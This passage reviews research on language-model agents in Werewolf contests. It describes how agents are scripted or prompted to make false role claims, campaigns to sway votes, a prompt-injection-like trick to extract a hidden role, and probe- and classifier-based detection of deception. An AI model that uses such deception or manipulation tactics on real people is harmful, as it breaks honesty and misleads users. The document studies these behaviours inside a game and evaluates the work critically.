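Tanaka and colleagues' possessed agent follows a script that reduces its risk of accidentally accusing the werewolf. On Day 1, a language model guesses from the Day 0 conversation who the real seer is, and the agent reports that this player is a werewolf. If the guess is right and the village believes the accusation, the village executes the seer, its best-informed member. However, the Day 0 greetings give the model little evidence unless the seer has already claimed the role.

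### Villagers who lie

A villager who poses as the seer halves the real seer's risk of dying if the werewolf picks its victim at random between the two. A seer who survives to Day 2 can share a second result before the last vote.

The drawback is that other villagers can no longer rely on the usual deductions. In the earlier example, Ben knew that one of the two claimants was working for the werewolf, because villagers never claimed. If villagers instead claim to be the seer one time in four, and the other invented rates stay the same, then from Ben's point of view the false claimant is the possessed, the werewolf or the other villager in the proportions 27:3:3. There is a 9% chance that the false claimant is a well-meaning villager, whose execution would waste a vote.

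The decoy also needs a way to drop the false claim. Withdrawing it before the vote may save the real seer from execution, but to the other players this looks much like a liar giving up. Keeping the claim can lead the village to act on an invented result.

### Keeping quiet

The werewolf does best by staying silent. In a 5-player village, it can hide among the villagers while the seer and the possessed argue, and it has no false result to defend. The villagers can expose it only by ruling out the other players, as in Ben's calculation.

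The seer can also keep quiet to avoid being attacked at night. In a small village, this may leave the false seer as the only claimant, and a real seer who speaks up later can look like the imitator. If the seer dies before speaking up, the other players never learn its results.

How well each of these choices works depends on what the other players expect. In *Simulation of Strategic Evolution in 5-player Werewolf*, Takeda and Toriumi (2019) simulated how strategies for this village might evolve over successive contests and found none that always beat the rest.

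### A game with two seers

*Beyond What to Say* includes part of a game played by copies of the University of Electro-Communications' 2026 agent. George is the werewolf, and Shion and Mio are villagers, so one of Mei and Midori is the seer and the other is the possessed. On Day 1, Mei reported that George was a werewolf. Shion was reported to be human, evidently by Midori. Shion, George and Midori voted for Mei, Mio voted for George, and Mei voted for Midori. The village executed Mei, and George killed Midori that night.

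Mei was probably the false seer. The paper calls her "a counter-claiming Seer", and she voted for her rival instead of the player she had named as the werewolf. If she was the possessed, the result she invented happened to identify the werewolf on her own side, and George helped to vote out his ally.

On Day 2 the three survivors had to decide which of them was the werewolf. The two villagers could draw different conclusions, because each knew only their own role.

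| If the real seer was | Mio can conclude | Shion can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mei, who accused George | George is the werewolf | George is the werewolf |
| Midori, who cleared Shion | George is the werewolf, because Shion is human | George or Mio is the werewolf |

Mio could conclude that George was the werewolf without knowing who had lied, as long as one of the two claimants was the real seer. Shion had a harder time because Midori's result only told him what he already knew about himself. Under the assumptions of Ben's example, the three remaining possibilities in Shion's column are equally likely, so George is the werewolf with probability 2/3. The attack on Midori weakens that conclusion. If Mio had been the werewolf, she would have known that Mei's accusation was false and that Midori was the real seer, which would have given her good reason to kill Midori.

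In the published lines, which stop before the vote, nobody made the deduction that was open to Mio. George asked her to explain again why she thought Mei was genuine, then suggested that a result based on a single statement was weak. Mio agreed, and asked George why he thought Shion was human. George had kept the discussion on Mei's credibility, which didn't affect what Mio could prove.

### GPTaku's expert rules

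By 2025, it had become common for exactly two players to claim to be the seer. In a Japanese contest that year, only the seer, the possessed and occasionally the werewolf made the claim, and by Day 2 the survivors' roles were often clear. Takuma Okada and Takeshi Ito of the University of Electro-Communications built the 2025 version of GPTaku to make the game less predictable. They took its rules from expert human players, who sometimes pose as the seer when they are villagers.

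GPTaku's seer always claims the role on Day 1. Its villager falsely claims to be the seer with a preset probability and draws an invented result. If the result is "human", the villager looks for a suspicious player and asks the others to vote that player out. If the result is "werewolf", it first checks whether the accusation is plausible given the other players' reports. If not, it withdraws its claim and argues against someone else. The possessed follows the villager's Day 1 rules because it knows no more than a villager does.

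The werewolf also invents a result, but it knows which reports that call other players werewolves are false. It uses contradictions to guess who the possessed is, then campaigns against any other player who claims to be the seer. On Day 2, if the villager thinks the possessed is still alive, it may claim to be the werewolf, hoping the possessed will join it in voting out the real werewolf.

In self-play, agents using these rules behaved in ways that Okada and Ito had not seen from earlier agents. Several players claimed to be the seer on the first day, and villagers' claims misled both the possessed and the werewolf. Such claims make roles harder to infer for both sides, and the village has to find the one real result among the invented ones.

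With the new patterns, GPTaku won 46.8% of its 77 games in the 5-player village of the 2025 contest, fifth of the eight teams, according to figures from Kano and colleagues. It won 16 of 30 games as a villager, 5 of 16 as the werewolf and 5 of 15 as the possessed. These are too few games to tell which rule was at fault for the losses.

Okada and Ito blame the rigid rules. GPTaku often misjudged whether to withdraw a claim, and villagers' false claims backfired when opponents responded well. When others began to suspect GPTaku, it tended to repeat itself instead of answering them. Okada and Ito did not measure how much any particular lie helped or hurt.

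### Who decides to lie

Okada and Ito's rules decided who claimed which role and how their agent, GPTaku, voted. ChatGPT only wrote the agent's sentences, including the false claims that the rules had chosen.

The 2026 agent leaves more to the model. Before it speaks, it generates several short private thoughts about what it might say, drawing on entries in its memory. The program ranks each entry by how closely it matches the latest utterance, multiplied by a weight and by a factor that shrinks with age. When the agent is the possessed, the program inserts a guideline for falsely claiming to be the seer at the start of Day 1, with a weight of 1,000,000. The guideline then outranks ordinary entries even when it matches the utterance very poorly, so it almost always reaches the model.

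The model still has to turn this guideline into a specific lie. It can choose how to present the claim and answer objections, and the prompt for its more deliberate thoughts allows deception where the role calls for it. The model could in principle ignore the guideline, but the designers chose the guideline's weight to make that unlikely.

| Agent and role | Decision to pose as the seer | Content of the lie | Wording |
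|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and colleagues' possessed (2024) | Always, by script | Model guesses the seer; script says to accuse that player | Model |
| GPTaku's villager, possessed and werewolf (2025) | Preset probability | Rules and random draws | Model |
| *Beyond What to Say*'s possessed (2026) | Guideline with overriding weight | Largely the model | Model |

Other teams also built false role claims into their agents. Kanolab-nw, an entry from Shizuoka University, had a function for the possessed to impersonate the seer, and Sato and colleagues wrote rules for when an exposed werewolf should make a counter-claim.

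Models have more freedom in subtler kinds of deception. Tanaka and colleagues' werewolf picks from a set of strategies, such as steering votes away from itself or asking the seer why it checked a particular player. George had general guidelines for his role, but the 2026 paper describes no script for when a claimed seer accuses him. In his private thoughts, he told himself not to deny Mei's result immediately and to question its basis first. The model chose this tactic itself, though its role required it to deceive.

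None of these teams tested the same agent without its script. The contest therefore shows that language models can make a false claim convincingly enough to affect votes, but not how often they would choose to do so.

### What counts as a lie

Mei's accusation shows why lies are hard to detect even with the full log. If she was the possessed, she lied when she said she had checked George, but she was right that he was the werewolf. An honest villager can also say something false by mistake, and a werewolf can mislead others with true statements.

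Studies measure deception in different ways. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) defines everything the mafia players say as a lie, then measures how well GPT-4 Turbo can pick out the two mafia members from a transcript. The result depends on how well they hide their roles, regardless of what they say. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) has the speaker and every other living player rate each statement for deception.

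*Telling FIBS* (2026) studies probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classifies statements by both the speaker's side and whether the statement is false. Its Werewolf data contain 1,673 examples of each of the four combinations, including 1,673 statements by werewolves and their human helpers in which a judge found no falsehood. The researchers had to stage all the false statements from the honest side by instructing a townsperson to say something untrue. Because they made the four groups equal in size, the totals do not show how often werewolves lie.

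*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports that werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns, across 100 games with 7,320 statements. The turns without deception help werewolves stay hidden. When other players flagged deception, they were right 71–73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was only 52%.

### Tells in werewolves' speech

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for wording that signals the werewolf role. They used 5,404 public utterances from 150 Chinese Werewolf games between 12 language models. Each game had 12 players, including a seer, other special roles and a "wolf king", a werewolf that often imitates those roles.

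Cui and colleagues compared 1,394 utterances by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They left out roles such as the seer because a seer talks about checks whether or not anyone is lying, which would distort the comparison. They counted words in 12 categories and adjusted the scores for the length of the utterance and the model that generated it.

Werewolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty. The differences were 0.074 and 0.072 on a scale of roughly dictionary matches per 100 words, far too small to identify an individual speaker as a werewolf. Werewolves also used fewer aggressive words. They seemed more emotional, by 0.139, but almost all of this difference came from the Chinese word *tai* ("too"), and without it the difference fell to 0.002. One werewolf had used the word to argue that two matching reports were "too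 much of a coincidence", which shows no particular emotion.

Three people who rated 392 utterances from 0 to 3, without knowing the speakers' roles, found clearer differences. After adjustment, werewolves scored 0.42 points higher for explaining themselves too much and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. They also referred to themselves more and sounded more emotional. The raters saw no clear difference in unjustified confidence, although the word counts had shown more certainty.

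Cui and colleagues then had five language models classify single utterances as a werewolf's or a villager's. Each prompt included two labelled examples of each kind from the model that had produced the utterance. Accuracy on 480 utterances ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Without examples, one of the five, GPT-oss, scored 54.6%. It labelled nearly all utterances as villagers' and identified only 14.6% of the werewolves' utterances.

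Trained text classifiers appeared to do much better. One distinguished the werewolf side, including the wolf king, from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. But the same type of classifier distinguished the village side's special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, even though both are on the same side. The classifiers were probably detecting what each role talks about. Utterances from the same game could also appear in both the training and test data, which would inflate the scores.

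The same problem affects the result closest to AI Wolf's standard lie. A classifier separated "fake seers" from real ones with 92.6% accuracy, but Cui and colleagues had identified the fake seers by searching the werewolf side's speech for seer-related words. A werewolf discussing someone else's claim could therefore be counted as a fake seer.

In a further experiment, six models wrote a speech for the same point in a game, once as a villager and once as a werewolf told to speak like a villager. The werewolf speeches used more words of certainty, a difference of 0.164. The conversation was identical in both versions, so the course of the game did not cause the difference. The instruction changed both the speaker's identity and its aim, so either could be responsible.

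Cui and colleagues did not check whether any utterance was true, and they had no games between people for comparison. The cues they found may be signs of a hidden role, of knowing one's teammates or of playing Werewolf in general. The cues also may not carry over to AI Wolf, which has different roles and much shorter English remarks. A classifier trained on one model's utterances was right only 52.7% of the time on other models' utterances, so any detector may do poorly in a contest where every team builds its own agent.

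### Two models of one person

In their conclusion on the 2025 contest, Kano and colleagues wrote that lying requires holding conflicting models of a person at once. They left open how far language models can do this. The idea resembles the layered beliefs in the project's 2014 paper.

George's game is evidence that a model can use several such views together. On Day 2, he privately thought of asking Mio how the roles would look to her if Mei were a fake. He was the werewolf, posing as innocent while considering what one player would believe under an assumption about another. He kept this consistent in the few lines that the paper prints.

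The agent's program also helped him by storing private thoughts separately from public speech. When the agent announces a vote, the prompt calls for a private reason that uses its true role and a public message based only on what everyone already knows. The program keeps the two in separate fields and sends only the message to the other players, but the model has to write both. GPTaku also had software to maintain its false claims, but it still failed to adjust them when other players became suspicious.

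## Persuading others how to vote

At the end of each day in the natural-language division, the server asks every surviving agent to vote for one player. Each agent's program puts the day's conversation, or a summary of it, into a prompt and asks a language model whom to vote for. Other players' arguments can change the vote only through the text of that prompt.

This does not work on every agent. In 2023 the agent sUper_IL, from the University of Electro-Communications, wrote its speech with ChatGPT but picked its votes at random, so no argument could have changed them. Other agents filter what other players say. *Influence of Utterance Impressions on Decision-Making in LLM-to-LLM Discussions* (Watanabe and Kano, 2025) prints the prompts of kanolab-nw, which bases its votes on bullet-point summaries. The summary instructions tell the model to keep only what matters to the game and always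 to include seers' results. An invented result should therefore reach the vote prompt, but a vague expression of doubt may not.

In a full 5-player village, three votes are enough to execute someone. The werewolf has its own vote and can often count on the possessed, so it needs to persuade one more player. In a full 13-player village, seven votes make a majority and the werewolf side has at most four. Fewer votes are enough if the other players split theirs among several candidates.

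### Three appeals in three turns

By 2024 sUper_IL used a language model to choose its votes, and it followed a fixed plan to persuade the other players when it was a werewolf. *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* (Qi and Inaba, 2024) describes a program that sends the model at least two requests for each utterance. The first asks the model to analyse the situation step by step from the rules, the agent's role and the conversation. The second adds this analysis to the prompt and asks for a reply of at most three sentences.

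In the printed example, the agent is a villager. Two players claim to be the seer, and the first calls the agent a werewolf while the second calls it human. According to the analysis, the second player is the real seer "because they divined you as human". If one of the two is the real seer, this conclusion is correct, because the first player's report is false. But the reason given is wrong, since a false seer can also call a villager human.

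From its third turn, the werewolf's analysis also has to name the player who threatens it most. The werewolf then calls for a vote against that player three turns running, with a different kind of appeal each time. The three kinds go back to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, and the prompt for each contains three sample speeches:

- The logical appeal comes first. One sample argues that the target defends itself too strongly, since a normal villager would be quieter.
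- The credibility appeal follows. The speaker claims to be a champion of Werewolf tournaments, or a psychologist who has noticed the target's eye movements, in a game played entirely in text.
- The emotional appeal comes last. The speaker calls the execution painful but necessary for the village.

The prompt for these speeches tells the model that it is a villager and asks for a suitable reason "even if it's a lie". The sample speeches would fit almost any target, and even the logical ones contain little that another player could check.

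Qi and Inaba include a complete self-play game with GPT-4o. The real seer, Agent 1, had identified Agent 5 as the werewolf on the first night. Agent 2, the possessed, also claimed to be the seer and said Agent 5 was human. Agent 5 then pushed for a vote against Agent 1, arguing that the accusation lacked solid proof, though Agent 2 had no more proof than Agent 1. The village executed Agent 1 by four votes to one.

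Qi and Inaba credit the werewolf's persuasive language for this. That language changed two votes at most, because the possessed already had good reason to vote against its rival. The two villagers had also heard a second supposed seer say that Agent 5 was not a werewolf, so they might have voted the same way without the werewolf's appeals.

On Day 2 the werewolf, the possessed and one villager were left, so the werewolf side could have won by voting together. But Agent 5, the werewolf, called three times for the execution of Agent 2, the possessed. Agent 5 had good grounds for recognising its ally, because a player who calls a werewolf human cannot be the real seer. Agent 2 and the villager both voted for Agent 5, and the village side won. Qi and Inaba take the failed appeals as a sign that the model was robust enough to resist persuasion, and they blame the loss on how poorly the other roles,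 particularly the possessed, adapted. The werewolf's choice of target was at least as much to blame, because the sequence of appeals adds pressure against whichever player the analysis picks.

In the 2024 contest, sUper_IL had the best overall win rate in both languages.

| Role | English: win rate (games) | Japanese: win rate (games) |
|---|---|---|
| Possessed | 50.0% (14) | 50.0% (8) |
| Seer | 61.5% (13) | 50.0% (8) |
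| Villager | 50.0% (20) | 62.5% (16) |
| Werewolf | 63.6% (11) | 87.5% (8) |
| All roles | 55.2% (58) | 62.5% (40) |

sUper_IL was also the most successful werewolf in each language, which Qi and Inaba regard as confirmation that it could persuade others to vote with it. Its lead over satozaki was tiny. As the werewolf, sUper_IL won seven of eight games in Japanese and satozaki won six of eight, while in English sUper_IL won seven of 11 and satozaki won six of 10. Across both languages, sUper_IL won 14 of its 19 games as the werewolf, and all the other teams together won 50 of 103. That gap is more interesting, but some of it will be luck, because sUper_IL is being singled out as the best of eight teams. The situation analysis could account for the rest, since Qi and Inaba did not enter a version without the appeals.

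### Reassurance and doubt

Watanabe and Kano first studied persuasion outside Werewolf, where neither roles nor earlier claims could affect the result. They had 13 copies of GPT-4o discuss two training plans for new employees, called Plan 000 and Plan 111. Four copies argued for one plan in a way meant to inspire trust and empathy, and four argued for the other by arousing anxiety or suspicion. The remaining five were told to stay neutral, knew nothing about the plans, and were the only ones to vote. Each copy could speak up to five times.

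Half of the discussions were about which plan the company should choose, and the other half were about which it should not choose. Watanabe and Kano also swapped the plans between the two groups, in case the models were biased toward one of the names. This made four combinations, each with 20 discussions and 100 votes.

| Question | Votes for the reassuring group's answer | Votes for the alarming group's answer |
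|---|---|---|
| Which plan should we choose? | 168 of 200 (84%) | 32 of 200 (16%) |
| Which plan should we not choose? | 23 of 200 (11.5%) | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |

Watanabe and Kano conclude that persuasion works best when its tone matches the question. The effect is large, and it held whichever plan each group supported. Tone may not be the only cause, because the groups also made different arguments. On the question of which plan to choose, the reassuring group described the benefits of choosing its plan, which is a more direct answer than the alarming group's description of the harm of not choosing its own. The voters also had no other information to base their choice on, whereas a Werewolf player has a role, a side and some claims to compare.

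An execution vote resembles the second question, since players decide whom they don't want in the village. Watanabe and Kano also judged from several self-play games that arousing doubt worked better in Werewolf, so they built this tactic into kanolab-nw for the 2025 contest.

### One last accusation

When kanolab-nw is the seer, the possessed or a werewolf, it uses its final utterance of the day to turn votes against one player. The seer targets a player it has found to be a werewolf or, if it has found none, a rival seer. The possessed targets the player it takes for the real seer. A werewolf picks at random among opponents who have claimed a special role, or among all its opponents if none have. The program puts the target's name into a prompt with a list of ways to make that player look bad, such as questioning the timing of a claim or asking why no seer has checked the player yet.

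Watanabe and Kano counted how often the village executed the player that kanolab-nw tried to get voted out. When kanolab-nw was the possessed in the 5-player village, this happened in 11 of its 15 attempts on Day 1. When its three copies were werewolves in the 13-player village, it happened in only two of 27 attempts over all days. In one of those two cases, nobody on the village side had voted for the target, and in the other, players had suspected the target since early in the game. Naming one of the other 12 players at random on Day 1 would match the execution about 8% of the time, so two in 27 is no better than guessing.

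The possessed probably succeeded more because of its false claim than because of its last remark. In the successful games, it had usually opened the day by posing as the seer and calling the suspected real seer a werewolf, and the others then discussed that accusation all day. The werewolves in the larger village made no such report, so they had to rely on their closing remark alone. The possessed won 10 of its 15 games, the best rate of any team in that role, but no version of the agent played without the closing remark, so the remark's separate effect is unknown.

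Watanabe and Kano give two reasons for the failures. First, the unsuccessful remarks often hinted at suspicion without asking for a vote. In one, an agent pointed out that no seer had checked Shunichi and asked if that wasn't highly suspicious. The model may have hinted like this because it was prompted to guide the others "naturally" and not to disturb the atmosphere. Second, at most two agents pushed the same target in the contest, while four speakers had pushed each answer in the experiment. Both explanations are plausible, but Watanabe and Kano did not count how often direct requests succeeded or test the effect of the number of speakers separately.

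A direct request for votes can also expose the speaker's role. *The Stackelberg Speaker*, a 2025 paper on training models to persuade, gives an example from a six-player game. In a draft speech, the seer announces its role, reports that Player 5 is a werewolf and demands a vote. A model then rewrites the draft into a speech that agrees with another player's caution and calls Player 5's silent agreement with an earlier attack suspicious. The new speech keeps the seer hidden from the werewolves but leaves out the result of the seer's check, which was the best reason to vote for Player 5.

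### The same message in other words

Changing how an agent speaks usually changes what it says as well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*. Their seven-player game has two werewolves, a seer, a bodyguard and three villagers. An agent first chooses a message in a fixed format, much like one in the AIWolf protocol, and a model then turns it into a sentence. The other players see only the sentence, so the researchers could reword it without changing the underlying message.

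They played 30 games, saved the game state at the start of each day, and replayed the days with one player's sentences reworded. Automatic checks compared the player numbers, roles and recommended actions in each rewrite with those in the original, and a second model judged whether the rewrite kept the reasons. If a rewrite failed twice, the other players received the original sentence.

The replays also needed a control, because the agents' DeepSeek model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Li and colleagues replayed a day without rewording anything, 14–16% of the other players' votes changed. A researcher who reworded one speech and replayed the day only once could easily mistake such a change for persuasion.

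One set of replays varied the range of vocabulary and sentence structure. For example, "shut down the Seer's info" in the simple version became "tried to stifle the Seer's information" in the elaborate one. Human readers and language models could tell the two apart every time, but the wording did not affect how much the other players trusted the speaker. On a scale from 1 to 10, the estimated changes in trust were about 0.01 points, with margins of error of no more than 0.03.

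The results for votes were less clear. Simple wording changed votes 4.2 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did, and elaborate wording 3.9 points more often. Neither difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for their 15 comparisons. Compared with the unchanged control, both differences were only about two points, because the neutral paraphrase happened to change slightly fewer votes than the control did.

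The other set varied politeness. Blunt speakers said "vote to execute P2 today", and friendly speakers added "let's stick together on this one" before the request. Some speakers used one style throughout, while others were friendly only to players they trusted, or only to players they distrusted. None of these settings had a clear effect on votes. In an exploratory analysis, constant friendliness lowered the village side's trust in the speaker by 0.08 points, which is too small to matter much even if the effect is real.

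Li and colleagues left hints out of the politeness replays because, when their rewriter turned accusations into hints, human readers agreed that the meaning had survived in only 8% of cases. A hint often leaves out whom the speaker accuses and why, so kanolab-nw's vague remarks may have failed because they lacked content.

The study used one model and followed each change for a single day. It also counted votes that changed in any direction, while a persuader needs them to change towards a particular player. Within those limits, it gives little reason to expect an agent to win votes by polishing its sentences. In ordinary play, 88% of the utterances that Li and colleagues classified were blunt, with almost no difference between werewolves and villagers.

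### Agreement and pressure

An opinion can spread from one agent to several without any new evidence. Kano and colleagues saw this in the logs of the 2025 contest, where one agent after another agreed with the same statement. Each agreement adds another line in favour of the statement to the next agent's prompt. If Daisuke accuses Chika and Emi supports him, Ben's prompt contains two accusations. A careful player in Ben's position would consider whether Emi knows anything that Daisuke doesn't, and she may well not.

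A game in He, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, shows how quickly agreement can spread. One person and seven language models were playing. The seer spoke first, without revealing its role, and mentioned "information" from the night that made Player 8 look bad. Three models then said in identical words that they most wanted to hear Player 8's explanation, and the human villager also suspected Player 8. Six of the eight players voted for Player 8, who was a werewolf. The others had some reason to trust the seer, because another player reported that the werewolves had attacked it. But nobody asked what the information was, and a werewolf could have made the same opening statement.

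Kano and colleagues also mention a cruder technique from earlier contests, in which an agent kept asking for another player's role until it got an answer. They compare this to prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in text a language model should treat only as information. A Werewolf agent is vulnerable because its prompt may contain both its secret role and its opponents' speech. The model may follow an opponent's instruction, such as "Tell us your role", and reveal the secret even though doing so loses the game.

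The technique does not always work, since the werewolves in Honda's 2024 practice games never confessed when the seer pressed them. Keeping the role out of the prompt used to generate public speech would help guard against it, but the model needs to know its role to lie well. A call to vote for someone can work the same way, because "Everyone, vote for Chika" is phrased as an instruction even though it is an argument from a possible liar.

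### Skill or compliance

When an agent changes another model's vote, the agent may be persuasive, or the other model may do what almost anyone asks. Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that small models are compliant, since they grew more suspicious of an accused player even when they distrusted the accuser. It is harder to tell which explanation fits the villager Benjamin in a successful game that Watanabe and Kano print. Shion, the possessed, had called Servas a werewolf, while Shizue had made a conflicting claim and cleared Benjamin. Benjamin announced that he would vote for Servas because Shizue had cleared him, although that was a reason to trust Shizue rather than Shion.

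He and colleagues tried to measure these tendencies in advance. They gave 12 models a 70-item questionnaire about situations such as negotiation and public speaking, and scored the answers from 0 (compliant) to 100 (persuasive). All the models scored between 86 and 95, so even the most "compliant" ones mostly chose the persuasive answer. Models then played eight-player Werewolf with random roles. The higher-scoring models won 40–51% of their games, while the lower-scoring ones won 54–57% and guessed other players' roles more accurately.

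He and colleagues conclude that compliance helps honest players cooperate and helps werewolves hide. To support the second claim, they fixed the roles in six ways and played 20 games with each. The more persuasive werewolves won 10% of games in two of these line-ups, while the more compliant werewolves won 45% in two others.

The detailed scores make this less convincing. They imply that the werewolves in both 10% line-ups were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, while one of the 45% line-ups had the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4. They also imply that the two most compliant models, GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5, won 45% of games as werewolves in one line-up and only 20% in another. General ability and the choice of opponents could explain much of the pattern. The questionnaire also does not measure how easily a model changes its vote when asked to.

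A direct test could use replays, as Li and colleagues did. Each replay would start from the same saved moment before a vote, with the same listening agent, and change only the last message the agent reads. One version of the message would give a sound argument, such as the deduction Mio could have made in the previous section, that George was the werewolf whichever seer was genuine. Another would give a faulty argument of the same length against the same player. A third would simply ask for the vote, and a fourth would not mention the player at all. Each version would need many replays, because about one vote in seven changes even when the message stays the same.

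If the bare request won as many votes as the sound argument, the listener would be complying. If both arguments won more votes than the request but did equally well, the speaker's rhetoric would be swaying a listener that could not judge the arguments. The test would show that the listener was weighing reasons only if the sound argument won the most votes. Repeating it with many pairs of agents would further distinguish the speaker's skill from the listener's compliance, since a skilled speaker should persuade most listeners and a compliant listener should give way to most speakers.

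None of these studies made that comparison. Researchers could easily try it with sUper_IL by replacing its appeals to logic, credibility and emotion with the words "Vote for Agent 1" three turns in a row.

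## Deciding when to speak

sUper_IL could make three appeals in a row because the server gave it three turns. When people play, nobody hands out turns, and the others notice who speaks up and who doesn't. A player who talks a lot risks contradicting an earlier statement, but one who says nothing can look like a werewolf trying not to attract attention. Keeping quiet is therefore a move, and it can go wrong like any other.

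A seer may keep quiet to avoid an attack, but withholding information does not reliably keep a player alive. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight-player games in which one player was told to care only about its own survival. Seers with this goal revealed their role in 20% of their utterances, compared with 36% for seers who played for their side. Yet self-interested players did not survive significantly more often. Having one on the village side lowered that side's win rate by about 14 percentage points on average, partly because self-interested doctors (the game's bodyguards) protected themselves.

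Under AIWolfDial's rules for the Turn-Based Track, an agent can stay silent by answering Skip, but it cannot choose when it speaks. If an agent is slow to answer an accusation, the others learn nothing from the delay, because the server shuffles the speaking order and may have put that agent last. Designers of earlier contest agents therefore worked on what an agent should say on its turn.

### Four utterances in ten minutes

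In the Anytime Utterance Track, the server signals the start of the day and then delivers each utterance to the other agents in real time. The conversation lasts ten minutes, and each agent can speak up to four times. Five players can produce at most 20 utterances, or one every 30 seconds on average, so some silence is unavoidable.

The server no longer spreads the utterances out, so an agent can use all four in the first minute and then be unable to answer an accusation or ask for votes. It can also wait too long and speak after the others have decided.

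### Bidding for the floor

In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), language models bid for each of the eight turns in a day's debate. A bid of 0 means the agent would rather listen, 1 means it has general thoughts, 2 means it has something specific and critical to add, 3 means it urgently needs to speak, and 4 means someone has addressed it and it must respond. The highest bidder speaks, and ties favour players the last speaker mentioned.

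In one game the seer exposed a werewolf called Ginger. Ginger and the other werewolf, Jackson, both bid 4 to speak, while everyone else bid 0 or 2. The seer had accused only Ginger, so Jackson's eagerness to speak could have been a clue for the village.

Speaking early has an advantage. Bailis and colleagues simulated a vote after every line of debate and found that, on average, a majority had formed between the second and fifth lines, so a player who saves its argument for the eighth line may be too late to sway the vote.

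Speaking often may put an agent at a disadvantage. In ten games between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.13 times per round and Gemini's 1.75 times. Gemini did better overall, especially as villagers, and Bailis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's talkative werewolves gave Gemini more chances to spot them. GPT-4's villagers also spoke more than Gemini's (6.25 times against 4.86), but this follows from the werewolves' figures, because the two teams share eight turns per round. GPT-4 also wrote longer and more formal speeches, which other players sometimes found suspicious, so the number of speeches may not have been the problem.

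The evidence on when a seer should come forward is mixed too. GPT-4's seers waited until round 2 on average, with the first round counted as 0, and villagers believed 67% of their reports about werewolves. Gemini 1.5 Pro's seers came forward earlier, at round 0.67 on average, and villagers believed 55%. Bailis and colleagues credit GPT-4's timing, but the older Gemini Pro's seers came forward almost at once, at round 0.11 on average, and villagers believed 75% of their reports. All these percentages come from few games.

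Fauchard and colleagues still used this bidding system in 2026. It gives agents some control over when they speak, but there is no penalty for bidding, and someone has to speak on every turn even if all the bids are low. In the Anytime Utterance Track, by contrast, all the players can be silent at once.

### A separate scheduler

Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, removed turns. Their agent played Mafia with people in an online chat. It used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. A scheduler prompt gave the model the chat so far and the current time, and the model returned only "send" or "wait". If it returned "send", it generated the message from a second prompt. The program then waited one second per word to imitate typing. Messages that arrived during this delay did not change the one it was about to post.

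The scheduler prompt also depends on how much the agent has talked. If the agent has sent less than an equal share of the messages (1/n for n active players), the prompt encourages it to speak. If it has sent more, the prompt tells it to let others have their turn.

Over 21 games, the agent averaged 4.28 messages per day phase, and the human players averaged 4.54. This similarity is partly due to the agent's prompt, which steers it towards an equal share of the messages. The gaps between its messages were also similar to the human players', and it won about as often as they did.

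After the games, 59.6% of the human players correctly identified the agent. A random guess among about seven other players would be right 15% of the time, yet Eckhaus and colleagues present the result as a sign that players struggled to detect it. The agent's timing may not have given it away, since players rated its timing 3.19 out of 5 and its overall similarity to a human 2.63. Its messages were also two and a half times as long as the human players' messages.

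The player who talked the most each day was the most likely to be voted out. This could mean that talking attracts suspicion, or that players under suspicion talk more to defend themselves.

Agents can talk far too much without the instruction to keep to an equal share. *Hidden in Plain Text* used the same two-stage design with GPT-4o but did not encourage agents either to speak or to wait. Games among ten agents averaged 269 messages of 110 words each, while comparable games between people averaged 73 messages of six words. Each agent sent roughly eight messages in a day of two and a half minutes, twice as many as the Anytime Utterance Track allows in ten minutes.

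### Thinking of something to say first

The bid and the scheduler each determine whether an agent will speak, and the agent writes a message only afterwards. Eckhaus and colleagues suggested that an agent instead write a possible message first and then decide whether to send it. The University of Electro-Communications' 2026 agent does roughly this, with a method that *Beyond What to Say* calls Adversarial Inner Thoughts.

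The method adapts a framework for friendly group chats that Liu, Wu and colleagues presented in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025). They found that GPT-4o correctly predicted the next speaker 70% of the time when someone had just been addressed. When anyone could speak, it was right 12% of the time, no better than guessing. They concluded that the decision to speak depends on motives that the conversation does not show. To find those motives, they asked 24 people to review their own group chats and explain why they had spoken or kept quiet at each point.

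The Werewolf agent starts thinking when a new message arrives or when nobody has spoken for ten seconds. It first searches its memory, which holds strategy notes and its own earlier thoughts, and retrieves the three entries with the highest saliency:

saliency = max(sim(x, u), sim(x, v)) × w × λ^(t − τ)

Here u is the latest utterance, and v is the model's one-sentence paraphrase of it, which helps when the original is too short to match anything. Sim measures similarity in meaning. For a strategy note, x is the note itself. For an earlier thought, x is the utterance that prompted it, so when an accusation is repeated, the agent retrieves what it thought the first time. The designers set the weight w by hand, and used a very large one to make the possessed player claim to be the seer. The last factor shrinks as the entry ages from time τ to the present, t. With λ at 0.95 per step, the value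 Liu and colleagues used, an entry from ten steps ago keeps 60% of its score. It would need a similarity of 0.84 to beat a new entry of equal weight with a similarity of 0.5.

The model then writes one quick thought and three deliberate ones. The quick thought reacts to the last few utterances, and its prompt forbids guesses about hidden roles. The deliberate thoughts also draw on the retrieved memories and a summary of the game. Each is a short plan for an utterance, such as asking a particular player for evidence.

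Another request rates how strongly the agent should want to express each thought, from 1.0 to 5.0. The model considers six criteria:

- relevance to the current discussion
- how naturally the thought fits into the conversation
- whether this is the right moment
- whether it provides or draws out useful information
- whether it helps the agent's side
- whether it avoids contradictions, suspicion and leaked secrets

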